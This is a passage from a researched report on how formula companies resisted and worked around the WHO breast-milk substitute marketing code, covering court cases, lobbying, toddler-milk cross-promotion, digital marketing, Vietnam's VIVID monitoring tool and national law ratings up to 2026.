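- The fines and other administrative penalties were void, because no statute had given the department the power to impose them.

The judges upheld the rest, including some rules that the companies had fought hard:

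- The rules could cover milks for children older than twelve months.
- Companies could not make health or nutrition claims for their products.
- Labels had to warn that powdered formula may contain harmful microorganisms.
- Companies could not sit on bodies that make breastfeeding policy.
- The department could refuse all donations from formula companies.

The association's lawyer had admitted in court that no technology could yet keep powdered formula free of contamination, which helped the case for the warning.

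The court upheld most of the department's provisions, and Baker and colleagues call the ruling overwhelmingly favorable to the department. But the two provisions it struck down were the ban on advertising, which is central to the Code, and the department's quickest means of punishing a company. The department could still have violators prosecuted under the Milk Code. A press release from the Senate of the Philippines, *Pia* (2007), quotes Senator Pia Cayetano as saying that Congress could still strengthen the law. The judges had left that option open, since they objected only to the ban coming from the department rather than Congress.

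Even so, the Philippine law was one of only 25 that WHO rated substantially aligned with the Code in 2020. For years, its enforcement depended mostly on people writing letters to the Department of Health, which then investigated. One account called this process "paper-based and bureaucratic".

### Thailand

Thailand relied on a voluntary code from 1981. In 2010, after many reports of violations, its National Health Assembly called for a binding measure, and in 2014 the health ministry began to draft one. The resulting 2017 law restricts advertising, samples, discounts, gifts, contact with mothers, sponsorship of health professionals and donations to health facilities.

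The department's draft also covered growing-up milk, the Thai "stage 3" formula for children over one, but the final law allows companies to advertise it. To find out why, Cetthakrikul, Baker and colleagues (*Corporate political activity of baby food companies in Thailand*, 2021) collected 447 public documents about the companies' activities and interviewed 34 people who had worked on the law, 28 of them government officials.

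Interviewees described a good deal of lobbying. None of the documents showed any, which is unsurprising because Thailand has no register of lobbyists. Companies asked to meet the health minister and senior officials, wrote to the prime minister and parliament to propose different wording for the bill, and tried to join the committees that reviewed the draft. One official believed they had also paid people to express concerns about the bill in newspapers. In a WTO committee, the United States, the European Union, Canada, Australia and New Zealand questioned whether the bill would restrict trade.

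The officials resisted the companies with some success. A team in the Department of Health prepared answers to the companies' arguments and won over a government agency that had initially opposed the bill and whose approval the cabinet needed. Officials also refused the companies' requests for seats on the committees that would carry out the law.

An academic whom the researchers interviewed had no doubt that the companies had weakened the law. Others said that government lawyers had cut provisions that repeated existing rules, and that officials lacked evidence to support some of their wording. These explanations can both be right, since lobbyists can use gaps in the evidence to argue against a provision. But only lobbying and pressure from trading partners explain well why the law dropped the product that companies most wanted to keep advertising. The evidence that companies weakened the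 law remains circumstantial, because the researchers had no access to company records and interviewed nobody from the industry.

### Methods used against laws elsewhere

Companies could intervene before a government had drafted a law. In Russia, Nestlé gave the authorities a draft law in Russian. Richter reports that the draft was much weaker than the Code and would have let companies advertise directly to mothers in maternity wards. A ministry short of lawyers saves months of work by accepting such a draft, but later negotiations start from the company's text.

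When Zimbabwe was about to pass a law based on the Code, Nestlé threatened to leave the country. Its British branch said the law would cost about 200 jobs and hurt the farmers who supplied it with milk, wheat, maize and sugar. Zimbabwe passed the law in May 1998, and Nestlé was still operating there when Richter wrote four years later. The threat was easy to make, and the government could not know beforehand whether the company meant it.

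Guatemala gave in to the threat of American trade sanctions. Its 1983 law prohibited pictures of infants on baby food labels, but the trademark of Gerber, an American company, is a baby's face, and Gerber refused to change its labels. In 1995 Guatemala's supreme court exempted imported baby food from the law. Baker and colleagues note that no dispute over formula marketing has ever reached arbitration at the WTO, but that the possibility may still discourage governments from regulating. A small country that exports mainly to the United States cannot easily risk such a dispute.

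South African companies formed the Freedom of Commercial Speech Trust, which lobbied on free-speech grounds against a national law on marketing infant food. The Trust said that advertising taught mothers with HIV how bottle feeding could keep them from passing the virus to their babies. Breast milk can transmit HIV, but a mother needs a test and a health worker's advice to know whether the risk applies to her, and advertising reaches mothers whether or not they have the virus. When companies made a similar argument in Swaziland, the health ministry asked them to leave education about HIV and breastfeeding to the government.

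In Pakistan, Nestlé told the health ministry that a draft law was "impractical and not workable" and therefore had no support from pediatricians or the industry. The company had long-standing financial ties with the Pakistan Paediatric Association, and some of the association's members sided with it. But the association's leaders then voted to support the law.

A front group lets companies lobby without using their own names. In 2007 Abbott, Nestlé, Wyeth, Mead Johnson and Fonterra set up the Infant and Pediatric Nutrition Association of the Philippines, whose executive director was a former congressman. Its website described it as the industry's platform, so "trade association" may be a fairer term than "front group", the term Baker and colleagues use. South Africa's Trust, whose name doesn't mention babies or milk, is closer to a front group.

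In 2012, the Philippine association supported a bill that would have limited the Milk Code to products for babies under six months and allowed free samples in health facilities again. Its supporters presented it as a measure for women's rights and informed choice. The bill had reached its third reading before UN agencies and campaign groups noticed it. They called it the "Milk Monster Bill" and explained its effects to its sponsors, many of whom withdrew their support. The bill failed in the House of Representatives, in what one person involved described as a "close call".

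Laws survived most of these attempts, but governments probably gave in more often than the record shows. Campaigners and researchers tend to write about bills that became public. A ministry that dropped the idea of a law after a private meeting with a company would leave little trace.

### The companies' stated position

Formula companies generally say they support breastfeeding and national laws based on the Code. In 1998 Nestlé said it had "actively encouraged national adoption of the WHO Code" in many countries, with strict measures and impartial monitoring. It also promised to obey national codes and all relevant legislation.

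Nestlé's conduct in Russia and Zimbabwe is hard to reconcile with the first claim, at least if "the WHO Code" means the whole text. The claim makes more sense if Nestlé meant national laws of the kind it proposed in the Philippines, which would cover only a child's first twelve months and leave companies free to fund doctors' education. A company that promises to follow national law also has a strong interest in what that law contains, because if parliament narrows it, the company can go on advertising and still keep its promise.

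Companies may have another motive for such promises. In *Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power*, a review of the industry worldwide, Baker, Russ and colleagues (2021) argue that companies adopt their own marketing policies to head off government regulation. The companies' objections to particular laws may still be sincere, and some were sound. The Philippine court, for example, agreed that the health department could not create its own fines.

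### The dispute at the 2018 Assembly

Resistance to marketing rules also returned to the World Health Assembly in May 2018, when the American delegation opposed a resolution promoting breastfeeding. According to press reports that summer, Ecuador had planned to propose the text but dropped it after American officials threatened trade measures and a cut in military aid. Russia proposed it instead, and the Assembly adopted a resolution that kept most of the original wording. The American health department denied any part in the threats.

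*Corporate political activity of the baby food industry*, a study of Nestlé's political activity in the United States that year, notes that nobody established a clear link between the delegation's conduct and formula companies (Tanrikulu, Neri and colleagues, 2020). The companies may not have needed to ask the delegation to act, since American officials had raised their own objections to the Code in 1981 and, more recently, to Thailand's bill.

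## How firms kept promoting formula around the rules, 1990 to 2020

The 1981 Code left it unclear at what age a milk stops being a breast-milk substitute, and many later national laws covered only formula for babies up to six or twelve months old. Companies responded with products for older children. They also kept paying doctors in ways the Code allowed and wrote marketing policies that were much weaker than the Code.

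### Milks for older babies and toddlers

Before the Code, companies mostly sold one kind of formula, for use from birth with no upper age limit. In 1984, when governments were starting to legislate, companies began to push follow-up formula (for babies of about six to twelve months) and toddler milk (for children of one to three), according to Baker and colleagues' worldwide review of the industry. According to an industry report, companies had renamed products "primarily to avoid regulation and restrictions on advertising".

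Children did not need the new products. *A Baby Formula Designed for Chinese Babies*, a study of advertisements on parenting apps, reports that WHO has held since 1986 that follow-up formula is unnecessary. *Infant formula and toddler milk marketing and caregiver's provision to young children* (Romo-Palafox, Pomeranz and Harris, 2020) describes toddler milk as typically fat-free cow's milk with vegetable oil and added sweeteners. Leading American health organizations advised against it in 2019 because it costs more than ordinary milk and has no unique nutritional value.

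Firms promoted toddler milk partly to avoid the law, but also because it keeps a family buying for two more years. American law lets them advertise both toddler milk and infant formula, yet in 2015 Nestlé, Abbott and Mead Johnson spent $16.8 million on advertising toddler milk in the United States and $9.8 million on infant formula.

Where the law bans advertisements for infant formula, companies can advertise toddler milk instead. They give the whole range the same name and colours and number the tins 1, 2 and 3, so an advertisement for number 3 also shows parents the brand of number 1. This practice, called cross-promotion, avoids the advertising ban in Article 5 because the restricted product does not appear in the advertisement.

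In Italy, companies could advertise follow-up formula but not infant formula. *Advertisements of follow-on formula and their perception by pregnant women and mothers* (Cattaneo, Pani and colleagues, 2015) examined whether parents noticed the difference. The researchers showed two advertisements for follow-up formula to 80 women in late pregnancy with their first child. At first glance, the women could not tell what the product was. They found the numeral 2 and the age of the baby in the picture ambiguous, and reading the text carefully did not resolve the confusion. The researchers also gave questionnaires to 562 mothers of children under three. Although infant formula could not legally be advertised, 81% said they had seen an advertisement for it, and 65% thought it was for a product to use from birth.

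Some of those mothers may have been remembering a shop display or a foreign magazine, but the pregnant women were looking at the advertisements.

Australian manufacturers agreed in 1992 not to advertise infant or follow-up formula, but they could advertise toddler milk without restriction (Berry, Jones and Iverson, 2011, *Relax, you're soaking in it*). *It's all formula to me* (2010) describes interviews with a small sample of fifteen women in the Sydney area who were expecting a first baby. The women correctly took toddler milk advertisements to be promoting a range that included infant formula, and they accepted the claims fairly uncritically.

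For *Perceived influence of commercial milk formula labelling on mothers’ feeding choices*, Conway, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 British mothers and found that they were drawn to tins from brands they knew from years of advertising. Since 2020, British law has specified how labels for infant and follow-up formula must differ. *Formula Labelling in the United Kingdom*, a later check of 57 labels, found that none followed this rule and all carried a stage number.

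Confusion between products can also affect what a baby eats. In 2017 Romo-Palafox and colleagues surveyed 1,645 American caregivers and asked them to identify the exact product they used from pictures of the packages. Among those with babies of six to eleven months, 11% most often served a toddler milk, which does not meet an infant's nutritional needs. Some may have deliberately switched an eleven-month-old early, and the sample was not random, but 11% is still a large share.

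### The guidance of 2016

In 2016 the World Health Assembly adopted resolution 69.9, which backed WHO guidance on promoting foods for infants and young children. WHO recommends breastfeeding for two years or beyond, so milk for an eighteen-month-old replaces breast milk just as infant formula does. The guidance therefore treats any milk marketed for children up to 36 months, including fortified soy milk, as a breast-milk substitute that companies should not promote. WHO also told companies not to sponsor meetings of health professionals.

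The guidance is not binding until a government writes it into law, and many have not. Thailand's parliament dropped toddler milk from its advertising ban the following year. Ecuador's law covers only products for children up to twelve months old. For *Assessing Compliance* (Tello, Silva-Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024), an agency monitored the media there for three months from October 2021 and recorded 2,884 television advertisements for breast-milk substitutes, which together cost nearly $1.9 million.

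The Philippines restricts the promotion of milks for children up to 36 months. *Cross-sectional multimedia audit reveals a multinational commercial milk formula industry* found only five promotional items there for milks aimed at children of one to three. Four milks for children of three and over, in packaging much like that of the restricted products, had 95 mentions. The age limit seems to have worked for the products it covered, but companies moved their advertising to milks for children just above it.

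### Doctors, congresses and research

Article 7 of the Code only lightly restricts the sponsorship of doctors and sets no rule for payments to their professional associations. Companies used this freedom heavily. Baker and colleagues report that 1,350 of Mead Johnson's 1,900 sales staff targeted hospitals and other health care settings in 2010.

The American market showed how valuable these contacts with doctors were. The three largest manufacturers had agreed with the American Academy of Pediatrics not to advertise to the public, which did them little harm because their salespeople already reached doctors. Nestlé had no such sales force when it entered the market in 1985. It ignored the agreement and began advertising directly to parents in 1988, and in 1993 it sued its rivals and the Academy, arguing that the advertising ban broke competition law.

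A 2019 survey of the websites of 114 pediatric associations found that 60% of the associations disclosed money from formula companies, ranging from 38% in Africa to 82% in the Americas. The share that received money may be higher, since some associations may not have disclosed it. Only 16% had published a policy on conflicts of interest. By 2017, the American Academy of Pediatrics was receiving $3.3 million a year from four companies, about 3% of its budget. In 2013, American hospitals were reportedly sending mothers home with formula samples in packs that carried the Academy's logo, a practice that has since ended.

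Companies also paid to train health workers. The Nestlé Nutrition Institute offers free courses to its 300,000 members in the health professions, and a Danone brand in Indonesia reached 80,000 midwives a year through a training programme. In China, salespeople at Danone's subsidiary Dumex broke the Code by bribing at least 116 people at 85 hospitals and health groups to promote its products.

The record on cow's milk allergy in Britain suggests that sponsorship changes what doctors prescribe, though this is difficult to prove. Prescriptions of special formula for the condition rose from about 105,000 in 2006 to 600,000 in 2016, far faster than the allergy could plausibly have spread. Formula makers or their marketing consultants had funded at least three clinical guidelines on the allergy, and across all such guidelines, 81% of authors reported a conflict of interest.

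Specialists sponsored by a formula company also devised a symptom score for cow's milk allergy, CoMiSS. Helfer, Henke-Ciążyńska and Boyle (2025) object in *Commercial influences on infant and young child feeding* that the score treats things most healthy babies do as warning signs. Almost all babies have loose stools in the first weeks of breastfeeding, for example. The score dates from 2014, too late to explain most of the rise in prescriptions, though it may have prolonged it. Some institutions have since cut ties with formula companies. The BMJ and its sister journals stopped taking formula advertisements in 2019, and Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health stopped accepting the companies' money.

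### Crying, sleep and intelligence

The Code does not define what it means for a label to idealize formula, so companies could argue that a claim about sleep or digestion merely described the product.

These claims appeal to a worry that nearly every new parent has. Babies cry and wake at night, and a mother may take this as a sign that she has too little milk. UNU's *The Lancet* (2023), a United Nations University press release for a series of papers on breastfeeding in that medical journal, lists this belief as a common reason for introducing formula. A label promising that formula will settle the baby reinforces the belief and presents formula as the remedy. If she then breastfeeds less, her milk supply does fall short.

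The series describes "comfort milks" for colic and poor sleep, which may contain prebiotics, partly broken-down proteins, xanthan gum or less lactose. *After Years of 'Pathologising' Normal Baby Behaviour to Sell Products* (Cullinan, 2023) reports that no clinical trials support the claim that these milks relieve discomfort. Similarly, for older children, Abbott worked with doctors and psychologists to define a condition called "feeding difficulties", in 2011 paid for a tool to diagnose it, and advertised enriched milk for picky eaters.

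Other labels use words like "brain" and "IQ", often because the formula contains DHA, a fatty acid found in breast milk. Researchers linked seven old trials of such formula to British school records. The children who had received DHA did no better in their exams at sixteen and, if anything, did worse in mathematics and English at eleven. The European Union still requires DHA in all infant formula, and Helfer and colleagues connect that decision to the industry's claims.

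Many parents believe the advertising. In the American survey, 52% of babies' caregivers agreed that formula can be better than breast milk for digestion and brain development, and 62% agreed that it can supply nutrition breast milk lacks. UConn Today's *Marketing Makes Dubious Claims About Infant Formula and Toddler Milks* reports that each extra point of agreement on a seven-point scale was associated with 45% higher odds of serving formula to a baby and 59% higher odds of serving formula or toddler milk to a toddler. The survey cannot show whether the beliefs led to formula use, because caregivers who already use formula have reason to think well of it.

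### Clubs and helplines

Article 5 bars marketing staff from seeking contact with pregnant women and mothers. Baby clubs and telephone "carelines" avoid this ban because the mother contacts the company. Advertisements invite her to join or call, and she can then talk one to one with company staff or a health professional about sleep, feeding or anything else. Companies can collect personal data and tailor their advertising to a parent's income and stage of parenthood. Industry-sponsored parenting apps offer chat at any hour, free samples and deals.

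Under Article 8 of the Code, marketing staff should not educate mothers about feeding, but a company can say that the nurse on its helpline does not work in marketing. The milk nurses of the 1960s did similar work, though they had to visit mothers on hospital wards, whereas mothers call the helpline themselves. Only the companies know how many callers went on to buy formula.

### What the companies' own policies cover

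Nestlé issued its first marketing policy in 1982. Most of its rivals issued theirs much later: Danone in 2011, Abbott in 2016, and the British company Reckitt, which bought Mead Johnson in 2017, in 2018. The companies promise to follow their own policy or national law, whichever is stricter. Baker and colleagues compared the policies in force around 2018, including the one from the Dutch dairy company FrieslandCampina.

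| Company | Ages of formula covered worldwide | Ages covered in "higher-risk" countries |
|---|---|---|
| Nestlé | None | 0 to 12 months |
| Danone | 0 to 6 months | 0 to 12 months |
| Reckitt | None | 0 to 12 months |
| Abbott | 0 to 6 months | 0 to 12 months |
| FrieslandCampina | 0 to 12 months | 0 to 12 months |

A country usually counts as higher-risk if more than 10 in 1,000 children die before the age of five or more than 2% are acutely malnourished. In other countries, Nestlé's policy added nothing to national law. Formula is most dangerous where water is unclean, which is a reason for stricter rules in higher-risk countries. But the Code has no exemption for rich countries, and it aims to protect breastfeeding as well as prevent deaths.

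No policy covered toddler milk. Three years later, the Access to Nutrition Initiative (ATNI, 2021), a nonprofit that scores food companies, found the same gap in all six policies it could assess, and no company had adopted the 2016 guidance. By 2024 Nestlé had extended its policy on formula for the first six months to every market, but it still covered follow-up formula only in some (ATNI, *BMS Marketing Index 2024*, 2024). FrieslandCampina now applied its commitments to milks for children up to three, but only in countries whose own rules covered those milks. Reckitt's policy was still limited to higher-risk countries in July 2025, according to its *Response and Corrective Action Plan on the 2024 Bureau Veritas Assessments* (2025).

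Companies do not always follow their own policies. Reckitt hired Bureau Veritas to audit its marketing in Malaysia. The *Independent assessment report of Reckitt Benckiser Plc’s marketing practices in Malaysia* found that the medical sales team's 2024 bonus targets named specific products covered by the company's policy, and recommended removing them. The Code ruled out such bonuses in 1981.

### FTSE4Good and the Access to Nutrition index

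Investors and foundations tried to improve these policies by grading them. FTSE4Good is a stock index for investors who care about companies' social and environmental records. At its launch in 2001, it excluded any company accused of breaching the Code, so it included no formula makers. None met the revised 2003 criteria either. Nestlé joined the index in March 2011, after another revision. The new criteria required "alignment" with the Code rather than compliance, and applied only to higher-risk countries, as Nestlé's own policy did.

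The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checks each member every eighteen months against 104 criteria, some of which go beyond the Code, such as disclosure of lobbying. *Providing Context to the FTSE4Good BMS Verification Process* (2017), published by FTSE Russell, which runs the index, credits the scheme with "catalyzing change and improvements in industry". The criteria were strict enough that some companies stayed out for fear of limits on their marketing. But Nestlé overstated what the audits showed. In 2014 its chairman cited them as proof that the company complied with the WHO Code, and in 2017 the company suggested that countries without full laws could pass rules based on the FTSE4Good criteria.

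ATNI uses a stricter standard, the Code together with later resolutions, and applies it in every country it studies. It scores companies partly on their policies, management and disclosure, and partly on their marketing in selected countries, where researchers count breaches in the media, in online shops and on labels. ATNI's *BMS Index 2024* (2024) covers 18 companies with about 76% of world sales and assesses marketing in China, Germany, Indonesia, Vietnam and the United States. FrieslandCampina came first with 37%, and Danone scored 23.5%. Abbott and Reckitt each scored less than 10%, and eight companies, most of them Chinese, scored zero.

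Scores had risen steadily over the earlier rounds. In 2016, 2018 and 2021, Danone scored 31%, 46% and 68%, Nestlé 36%, 45% and 57%, and Reckitt 5%, 10% and 32%. The 2016 and 2018 scores come from Baker and colleagues, and the 2021 scores from FoodNavigator-USA's *Despite improvement in infant formula marketing major gaps persist* (2021). ATNI had changed its method by 2024, a spokesperson told NutraIngredients (*Danone, Nestlé, Kraft Heinz baby food 'unfit for promotion'*, 2024), so the drop that year does not show that conduct got worse.

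Better conduct does not explain all of the earlier rise in scores either. Kraft Heinz's score rose from 0% to 38% in the round when it first showed ATNI its marketing charter, and Reckitt published a fuller policy. ATNI's *Breast-Milk Substitutes and Complementary Foods Marketing Index 2021* (2021) reports that Danone and Nestlé complied better in the Philippines and Mexico, but the Philippines also has one of the stricter laws. Companies had reason to care about their scores because B Lab, which certifies firms as socially responsible, used the 2021 index to decide which formula makers were eligible for certification, according to its *Danone Group Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes Disclosure*. Scoring probably led companies to write and publish better policies, but there is little evidence that it reduced promotion.

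Researchers counted 1,614 breaches in the five countries of the 2024 index. Danone had the most, with 290, yet ranked among the top five companies. This is partly because it sells a lot of formula and partly because the score also rewards good policies. Of the labels, 98% had at least one breach. Toddler milks accounted for 893 breaches, or 55%, though they make up only about 40% of sales. ATNI sees this as a sign that laws against advertising infant formula work. It also fits the older pattern of companies moving their advertising to whatever the law did not restrict.

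### The Lancet series and the industry's reply

Rollins, Piwoz and colleagues gave the fullest account of these methods in *Marketing of commercial milk formula* (February 2023), one of the three papers in the Lancet series. Drawing on national surveys, company reports, case studies and two multi-country studies, they argue that the methods form a single system aimed at parents, health professionals, science and policy. For example, a company may fund a study, promote it to doctors at a congress it sponsors, and print the claim on its tins. Lobbying helps to keep these practices legal. Because a law that bans one method leaves the others available, the researchers call for a binding treaty that would end the marketing of formula but not its sale.

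On the day The Lancet published its series on breastfeeding, the British manufacturers' trade association, BSNA (2023), responded that its members supported the Code and that parents should be free to choose how to feed their babies. In August, two international trade associations wrote to The Lancet that the series gave the misleading impression that advertising was the main obstacle to breastfeeding. BSNA's *Industry Response to The Lancet Series on Breastfeeding* (2023) summarizes their letter, in which they called for better maternity leave, workplace policies and funding.

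The series itself had made the point about leave, citing a review in which women with at least three months' maternity leave were at least 50% more likely to continue breastfeeding than women who went back to work sooner. The associations have a stronger case if they mean that nobody has worked out how much of the shortfall in breastfeeding is due to marketing. Rising incomes, city life and paid work also discourage breastfeeding and have contributed to the growth in formula sales.

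The associations also defended "transparent, science-based interactions" with health professionals. Some babies need formula, and their doctors should understand what is in it, but companies can supply that information, as the Code allows, without paying for the congress.

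## Digital marketing and the Code's results by 2026

By the early 2020s, formula companies had moved much of their promotion online. The Code bans promotion to the general public in every medium, and World Health Assembly resolutions have mentioned electronic communication since 2001. But inspectors and campaigners had learned to apply the ban to posters, tins and television, where they could usually see the advertisement, identify the company behind it and find a government with authority over that company.

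### Advertisers, audiences and borders

When a mother with five thousand followers posts a photograph of her baby beside a tin of formula, the manufacturer may have paid her, sent her free tins or known nothing about the post. WHO (2025) reports that baby food companies fund many endorsements and online "support groups" without disclosing it. *Implementation of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (Ching, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies persuade mothers to promote formula to their own contacts.

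Article 5 bans promotion to the general public without saying who the ban applies to, so an influencer's paid post breaches the Code. But most of the Code's other rules, such as the ban on samples, apply to manufacturers, distributors and their marketing staff. To hold a company responsible for a post, an inspector needs evidence of payment, which perhaps only the company and the influencer have. If no company was involved, a mother who posts about formula is telling other parents what she feeds her baby, and few governments would want to forbid that.

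Targeted advertising is also harder to monitor. Everyone who walks past a billboard sees the same advertisement, but social networks use data about users' interests, activity and purchases to choose who sees each one. A pregnant woman may see formula advertisements every day while a health inspector sees none. IBFAN's monitors had gathered evidence by visiting clinics and shops, but to see targeted advertisements they would need access to mothers' phones or the platform's records.

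Online promotion also crosses borders easily. A Spanish-language video made in one country can reach mothers throughout Latin America, including countries where it would be illegal on television. A government can fine a manufacturer with a local subsidiary, but it has little power over an influencer who lives abroad. WHO's report on the digital marketing of tobacco, alcohol, food and formula (WHO, 2024) devotes a chapter to how far a national law should reach. It also discusses laws on consumer protection, the media, personal data and digital markets, which give regulators other than the health ministry a way to act.

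### WHO's studies of 2022

In 2022, WHO and UNICEF published a survey of more than 8,500 women and over 300 health professionals in Bangladesh, China, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. IBFAN's *Breastfeeding Advocacy Toolkit* describes it as the largest study of its kind. Just over half of the parents and pregnant women had encountered marketing from formula companies. The share was 84% in the United Kingdom, 92% in Vietnam and 97% in China.

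The survey covered all kinds of marketing, including television and contacts with health workers. It relied on women's memories, and people do not always remember which product an advertisement was for. Still, it shows that in several large markets, including some with laws against promotion, nearly every new mother had encountered such marketing.

A second WHO report that year covered only digital marketing. Researchers used commercial software that tracks social media conversations to collect about 4 million posts on infant feeding from the first half of 2021. Formula brands posted around 90 times a day on the accounts in the sample and reached 229 million users, three times as many as non-commercial accounts reached with information about breastfeeding.

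People reached by a post may not have read it, and a parent with accounts on several platforms may be counted more than once. The comparison with non-commercial accounts is more useful than the total because the same method produced both figures. That comparison may understate the brands' advantage, since posts by apparently independent parents do not appear under a brand's name.

### The Hong Kong posts

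*A Content Analysis of Digital Marketing Strategies of Formula Companies and Influencers* (Ng, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) examined online marketing in Hong Kong, which has had a voluntary code on formula marketing since 2017. The researchers searched Facebook and Instagram for hashtags containing the names of five large manufacturers or their brands, and kept posts by local parents with at least 1,000 followers. They added the companies' own posts, videos and webpages. Most of the material dated from September 2019 to August 2021.

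Of the 1,849 items collected, 1,036 concerned milks for children under three, which the Code covers. Influencers produced 493 of these and the companies produced 543. All of the influencers' items and 95% of the companies' broke at least two of the Code's provisions.

The result for influencers is less striking than it sounds. The researchers found the posts by searching for brand names, and any promotion of a milk for children under three breaks the Code, so no promotional post could have complied. The figures also do not show how much formula promotion a typical parent in Hong Kong sees.

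About three-quarters of the companies' promotional items and 43% of the influencers' offered an incentive to buy, such as a gift, discount or club membership. Half of the companies' promotional items sought contact with pregnant women or mothers. Abbott offered samples in 46 of its 61 items, while Mead Johnson, FrieslandCampina and Nestlé offered none. Companies selling similar products in the same city therefore behaved quite differently, and at least three of them evidently did not need to offer samples online.

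Ng and colleagues could not establish which influencers the companies had paid, but they noticed that many influencers promoting the same brand at about the same time used similar captions. This suggests that a company or its agency had supplied the text. The researchers call influencer promotion a "grey area" in both the international and the Hong Kong code.

The study also counted likes, comments and shares. Among influencers' Instagram posts, an appeal to parental love was associated with about 550 more interactions, and a claim about health or nutrition with about 590 fewer. Celebrity endorsement was associated with about 1,600 more, but celebrities already have more followers, and the analysis adjusted only for which company's products the post promoted. Rules against unproven health claims would not cover the more popular emotional appeals.

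### WHO's guidance and the 2025 resolution

In 2022 the World Health Assembly asked WHO for guidance on digital marketing, which WHO published in November 2023. Under the guidance, governments should make sure their bans cover every digital channel and give legal duties to manufacturers and others who take part in the marketing. The Global Breastfeeding Collective's *Regulating Digital Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* lists ten main recommendations, including some on cross-border enforcement. The guidance also applies to foods for infants and young children that are not breast-milk substitutes.

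In May 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution WHA78.18, which calls on countries to regulate digital marketing and build monitoring and enforcement systems. WHO describes the resolution as expanding the Code's provisions. It makes arguing that the Code does not apply to social media harder for companies, but it is only a recommendation, like the Code itself. According to the Global Breastfeeding Collective, fewer than 20% of countries explicitly ban the promotion of breast-milk substitutes on digital platforms.

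A country whose law bans all advertising may not need to mention the internet, so the 20% figure probably understates how many governments could act against online promotion. An explicit rule still helps because it settles in advance whether a sponsored post or an online discount counts as advertising.

### Vietnam's violations detector

Even with a clear law, a regulator must still find the advertisements. For IBFAN's *Look What They Are Still Doing*, members in several regions searched the internet by hand from 13 December 2024 to 12 January 2025. Volunteers can collect examples this way but cannot check thousands of pages a day.

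Vietnam has automated part of this work. A nutrition initiative called Alive & Thrive and the technology firm Hekate built a program called VIVID, short for "virtual violations detector", with professionals from the health and information ministries. Backholer, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of Vietnamese laws related to the online marketing of breastmilk substitutes*, describe how it works:

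1. VIVID visits a fixed list of company websites, social media pages and online shops every day and collects their posts.
2. An image-recognition model looks for objects in pictures and videos, after training on a library of relevant images.
3. A second model finds and reads any text inside the images.
4. Language software analyzes all the text to work out the intent of the message.
5. A set of if-then rules decides whether the post violates the law and, if so, which article.

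In 2022 VIVID scanned 16,511 posts and flagged 3,743 of them. A researcher checked each flagged post by hand and confirmed 3,372, or 90%. These posts contained 6,810 violations of various articles.

The 90% means that nine out of ten of VIVID's alarms were correct. Nobody checked the 12,768 posts it passed, so the number of illegal advertisements it missed is unknown. VIVID automatically adds the images it flags to its training data, so an early mistake could make similar mistakes more likely. Alive & Thrive employs several of the researchers who evaluated the tool, and an outside team could usefully check a sample of the posts that VIVID passed.

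VIVID captures only what companies publish on the listed pages. It misses advertisements that a platform shows to selected users, unless the company also posts them publicly, as well as marketing through influencers and private parent groups. These are the methods that made online marketing hard to monitor.

VIVID still found problems that manual monitoring might have missed. Online shops were responsible for 1,363 of the confirmed advertisements, slightly more than the formula manufacturers. Two shops, TutiCare and Kidsplaza, had more than 500 each, while Nestlé had 73. An inspector who watched only the multinational companies would have missed most of the problem. In 723 cases, VIVID found formula that companies had registered as a "supplementary food" or something similar, a category outside the marketing rules. Finding these cases shows the government which loophole to close, although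 it doesn't help a regulator punish anyone.

Backholer and colleagues report that Vietnam has built VIVID into its official monitoring, with features for tracking enforcement, but they report no resulting fines or other penalties. Vietnamese law provides for fines, suspension of advertising permits and publication of violations, but enforcement has depended mainly on complaints from civil society. The program makes finding violations much cheaper, but officials must still decide to act on what it finds. Alive & Thrive has since extended it to nine other countries, where it checks posts, mostly in English, against the Code itself.

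### National laws in 2026

WHO, UNICEF and IBFAN score national laws from 0 to 100 on how much of the Code and later resolutions they contain. According to WHO's *Breastfeeding for a sustainable start in life* (2026), laws that score 75 or more are "substantially aligned", those that score at least 50 but less than 75 are "moderately aligned", and those that score lower contain "some provisions". Having only a voluntary agreement counts as having no legal measure.

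The latest assessment, WHO's *Marketing of breast-milk substitutes* (2026), covers 194 countries. The 2026 figures in this table come from press accounts of that report, the 2024 figures from Ching and colleagues, and the 2020 figures from *Assessing the Effectiveness of Policies Relating to Breastfeeding Promotion, Protection, and Support*, a plan for a study of Southeast Asia.

| Year | States with some legal measure | Of these, substantially aligned | States with none |
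|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 136 | 25 | 58 |
| 2024 | 146 | 33 | 48 |
| 2026 | 148 | 37 | 46 |

The number of states with strong laws grew by almost half in six years, but they still make up less than a fifth of all states. Some of the improvement may not reflect new legal protection. WHO notes that a few countries in the Western Pacific improved their record after 2024 either by strengthening their laws or by identifying older ones that already matched parts of the Code. Australia and New Zealand moved out of the lowest category by 2024 because their food standards include some of the Code's labelling rules, but they still left marketing largely to voluntary agreements. The Australian competition regulator has since refused to reauthorize the country's 1992 agreement with manufacturers. It doubted that a voluntary agreement was effective, found this one's scope too narrow for modern digital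 marketing, and recommended that the government consider a binding law.

Companies can still break the law in a country with a high grade. Vietnam rose from 73 points to 79, entering the top category, after it updated its penalties by decree in 2021. VIVID found its 3,372 illegal or evasive advertisements the following year. The grade takes account of a law's provisions for monitoring and enforcement, but not of whether anyone carries them out.

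Many national laws lack basic provisions. In 2020, only 73 countries clearly identified which government agencies were responsible for monitoring, and only 82 defined penalties for violations. At least 54 of the 136 countries with legal measures therefore had no defined penalty. By 2024, only 38 countries clearly covered milks for children up to age three.

### Whether the laws increase breastfeeding

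*World Breastfeeding Week* (2026), by the WHO-hosted health partnership PMNCH, reports that exclusive breastfeeding rates average 54% in countries with laws substantially aligned with the Code and 24% in countries with no legal measures. If the laws caused the whole difference, they would more than double the rate.

They almost certainly did not. A confounder affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can be linked even if neither influences the other. Income is an obvious example. In richer countries, more mothers can afford formula and more work away from home, and many of these countries have never passed a law on formula marketing. In South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 8% of babies under six months received formula in 2019, regardless of local law. Breastfeeding rates may also influence the law, since a government can restrict formula marketing more easily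 where breastfeeding is already normal and the industry is small.

PMNCH lists the 54% and 24% beside the results of other measures, such as counselling, which increased exclusive breastfeeding by 58% in a review of 16 studies. These numbers are not comparable, because the counselling studies measured what happened after counselling began, while the figures on laws only compare two groups of countries. In describing the 2026 report, WHO is careful to write of "associations" between strong laws and breastfeeding.

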